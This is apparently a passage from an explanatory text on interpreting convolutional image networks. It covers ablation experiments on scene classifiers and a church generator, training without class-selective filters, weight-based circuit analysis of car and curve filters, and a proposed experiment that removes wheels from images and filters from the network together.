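The accuracy in the middle column weights ski resorts and other scenes equally, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50 per cent. Without the 20 filters, the network can hardly recognise ski resorts, yet it does almost as well as before on scenes in general. The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important filters reduced the equally weighted accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

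The classes must share many of these filters, because there are 365 lists of 20 and only 512 filters, so the average filter is on about 14 lists. Bau and colleagues also found that filters important to many classes tended to match a concept better than those important to one class or none. This would be expected if the filters detect things that occur in many scenes, such as snow or trees.

The experiment shows that recognising a ski resort depends on a few filters, but the claim that it depends on their response to snow still rests on the filters' labels. The experiment is also more relevant to objects than to parts, because filters in this layer matched 51 kinds of object and only 22 parts. The list of parts included the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object, which Bau and colleagues generated automatically.

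In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues changed the filters' responses by adding noise to photographs instead of setting the responses to zero. Noise too faint to see made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It weakened the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree filters and strengthened those of the bed, head and sofa filters. Over 1,000 altered photographs, the filters whose responses changed most were those that ablation had identified as important. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure searches for noise that changes the class scores, and the easiest way to change them is through the filters that affect them most.

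### Removing trees and adding doors

A scene classifier has no output for "tree", so one can only infer from its class scores that it has lost its evidence of trees. In a network that generates images, the effect of removing filters is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues took a generator trained to produce pictures of churches and removed the 20 filters in one layer that best matched trees by IoU. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

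This experiment comes closer to meeting the causal criterion than the ski resort experiment did, because Bau and colleagues chose the filters by what they matched, not by how much damage removing them did. The effect was also specific to trees. But almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other filters must help to produce trees.

They also forced 20 door filters to a high value at different positions. If the position was on a building, especially over a window, a door usually appeared, with a size and style that suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same activations almost never produced a door. The door filters therefore contribute to a door only when the surrounding activations are suitable, and a researcher who tested them only in the sky would have concluded that they did nothing.

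### Training without class-selective filters

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a filter, but not whether the network needed to learn such a filter in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled class selectivity during training. They minimised

$$\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity index of the network's filters. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

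In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Reducing it further, to 0.12, returned accuracy to its original level. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing the index 2.5-fold did not affect accuracy, and reducing it about 20-fold changed accuracy by only 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

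A network could keep its selectivity by moving it from single filters to combinations of filters. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the combination with the highest class selectivity, and found that its selectivity fell too. They conclude that networks don't need class-selective filters to classify images.

But class selectivity is different from part selectivity. Suppose a network distinguishes six kinds of animal, and one filter fires equally strongly on the eyes of all six and on nothing else. The filter detects eyes perfectly, but its class selectivity is zero. A filter that fires on blue sky may be highly selective for aeroplanes without responding to any part of one. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't measure selectivity for features, so their result may not apply to it. Leavitt and Morcos mention an experiment by Ukita in which removing filters selective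 for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones.

The two kinds of selectivity overlap when only a few classes have the part. In CIFAR-10, a filter that responds equally to the wheels of cars and lorries, and to nothing in the other eight classes, has an index of 0.8. A network whose average index is close to zero can't have many filters like that. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a network can work without separate wheel filters, but a network that has learned a wheel filter may still use it.

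### Evidence from the weights

The weights that connect a filter to the next layer show directly how the network can use the filter's response. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car filter in the middle of InceptionV1 that combines the outputs of window and wheel filters in the layer below. Its grid of weights for each input also specifies where that filter has to respond, so the car filter responds when there are windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom.

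Here is a simplified version with invented weights:

```
from the window filter     from the wheel filter
 1  1  1                   -1 -1 -1
 0  0  0                    0  0  0
-1 -1 -1                    1  1  1
```

If the window filter outputs 1 at all three positions in the top row, and the wheel filter outputs 1 at the bottom left and bottom right, the sum is $3+2=5$. For an upside-down car, the sum is −5, which ReLU replaces with zero. Without the wheel filter, the upright car scores only 3. We can therefore predict the effect of ablation from the weights. Olah and colleagues regard this as a strength of the approach, because editing the weights can prove the prediction wrong.

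The car filter's weights show that it uses the output of the earlier filter, but not that the earlier filter detects wheels. Tarmac is also found below a car's windows, so a tarmac filter could be connected to the car filter by the same grid of weights. The path from the car filter to the network's final answer is also hard to follow, because the next layer spreads the response to cars over several filters that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues give this as an example of superposition.

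### A well-supported claim about curves

The most thorough case for a single group of filters concerns curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten filters in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which prefers curves at a particular angle. They divided the statement "these filters detect curves" into four claims and tested each one separately:

| Claim | Main evidence | Weak point |
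|---|---|---|
| The curve itself activates the filter, not something that accompanies it | Images optimised to activate the filter show curves, even when the method rewards variety | The method finds only what activates the filter most |
| The filter responds to many kinds of curve | Drawn curves activate it across a wide range of sizes and colours | Tiny changes in a drawing can change the activation sharply |
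| It responds to nothing unrelated | One researcher labelled over 800 images from every level of activation without seeing the activations | Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves account for only 55% of the filter's total activation |
| Together, the filters cover every angle | As an image turns, one filter stops responding and the next one starts | There are gaps between some angles |

Cammarata and colleagues think the 55 per cent figure is too low, because many of the other images contained faint curves that the researcher had missed. But most of the images labelled as curves activated the filter weakly or not at all. Labelling errors may also explain part of this, since curves are rare and a few mistakes among the many weak responses can outnumber the real curves. Cammarata and colleagues decided against publishing a precision–recall curve for this reason. Gorton's autoencoders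 partly filled the gaps between angles.

None of these four claims concerns what the network does with the response, but Olah and colleagues provide evidence about this. Filters for circles and spirals in the next layer use the curve filters as one would expect, with positive weights arranged along the shape. Olah and colleagues also report setting a curve filter's weights by hand, based on their account of how it works, and getting similar responses. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes this reconstruction in more detail.

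No single test here is conclusive, but a filter that merely responded to something correlated with curves would be unlikely to pass all of them. Wheels would be harder to test this way because they normally appear with a car and a road, whereas a researcher can draw a curve on a blank background and vary its radius. Olah and colleagues suggest using 3D models to test a filter for dogs' heads, and researchers could do the same for wheels.

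### What ablation can miss or distort

Removing one of two identical wheel filters may have no effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that different units do represent some of the same features, which makes the network robust to damage. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Amjad and colleagues that found selective units unimportant when they were removed one at a time, although removing them cumulatively suggested that they were useful.

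Training also affects how much a single filter matters. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the fifth-layer filters in each round of training AlexNet, the network learned not to rely on any one of them. Removing a single filter afterwards did much less damage to the worst-affected class, even though the network's overall accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. Researchers can allow for duplicate filters by removing all the filters that match wheels together and comparing the result with removing the same number of other filters.

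Another problem is that ablation can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Zero is a normal value for a filter that is usually inactive, like the curve filter above, which fires in only 11 per cent of cases. But suppose a filter outputs 2 when there is no wheel and 5 when there is one. Setting it to zero gives the next layer a value it has never received, instead of the 2 that normally indicates no wheel. Any drop in accuracy may be due to this unusual value.

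Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a filter's output with its average at every position of the feature map did more damage than replacing it with zero, possibly because averages can be unnatural too. If a wheel filter outputs 10 at some position in 5 per cent of photographs and 0 in the rest, its average there is 0.5, which it never outputs. Using the averages everywhere gives the network faint signs of a wheel all over every photograph, even those without wheels.

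Even a large and specific effect can be misinterpreted. Removing a tarmac filter would reduce accuracy on cars and bicycles more than on boats, just as removing a wheel filter would. The bed filter's effect on bedrooms and youth hostels would be much the same if it detected pillows. Accuracy can also fall when the evidence for the right class is unchanged. If the score is 5.0 for "car" and 4.9 for "lorry", removing a filter that counts slightly against lorries can change the answer to "lorry" without changing the score for "car". It is therefore better to measure the scores themselves.

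### Removing the part and the filter together

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed filters from AlexNet and blacked out parts of the image, but in separate experiments. Combining the two would distinguish between most of these explanations. A researcher would run each photograph of a car, with and without its wheels, through the network, with and without the filter, and compare the score for "car" across the four combinations.

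If the filter matters because it detects wheels, removing it should lower the score only when the photograph has wheels. The table gives hypothetical scores for a car that starts at 10 and falls to 6 when the wheels are gone:

| What the experimenter removes from the network | Wheels, network intact | No wheels, network intact | Wheels, after removal | No wheels, after removal | Cost of removal with wheels | Cost without wheels |
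|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only wheel filter | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| One of two identical wheel filters | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both identical wheel filters | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| A tarmac filter | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A filter whose removal disrupts the whole network | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Ordinary ablation measures only how much removing the filter hurts performance on images with wheels. By that measure, the tarmac filter looks almost as much like a wheel filter as the real one does. Measuring the effect on images without wheels distinguishes the two. In the last row, as in the first, removing the wheels no longer matters once the filter is gone, but in the last row this is only because the network has stopped working properly. The effect on images without wheels distinguishes these two cases as well.

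The researcher has to remove the wheels from the image without leaving other clues. A grey or black patch is an unusual object that may activate the filter, and it may also hide some of the tarmac. Rendered images would avoid this, since they can show the same car on the same road with and without wheels. As a control, the researcher should also remove something of similar size, such as a door. Removing the wheel filter from the network should reduce its performance by about as much whether or not the car has its door.

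Instead of setting the filter to zero, a researcher with rendered pairs can also run the network on the car with wheels but replace the filter's feature map with the one it produced for the same car without wheels. The filter then has the values it would have if the wheels were missing, though these may not fit the other filters' responses. If removing the wheels from the picture lowers the score by 4, and replacing the feature map lowers it by 3, most of the effect of the wheels passes through the filter. Running the network on the car without wheels, but with the filter's feature map from the car with wheels, should raise the score.

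A filter that responds to both wheels and dinner plates would still pass the test if the photographs showed only cars, because they would contain no plates. The researcher would need to repeat the experiment with kitchens, removing the plates and measuring the score for "kitchen". A filter that responds to dark round shapes near the ground would also pass, unless the rendered cars included the recoloured or raised wheels suggested earlier.
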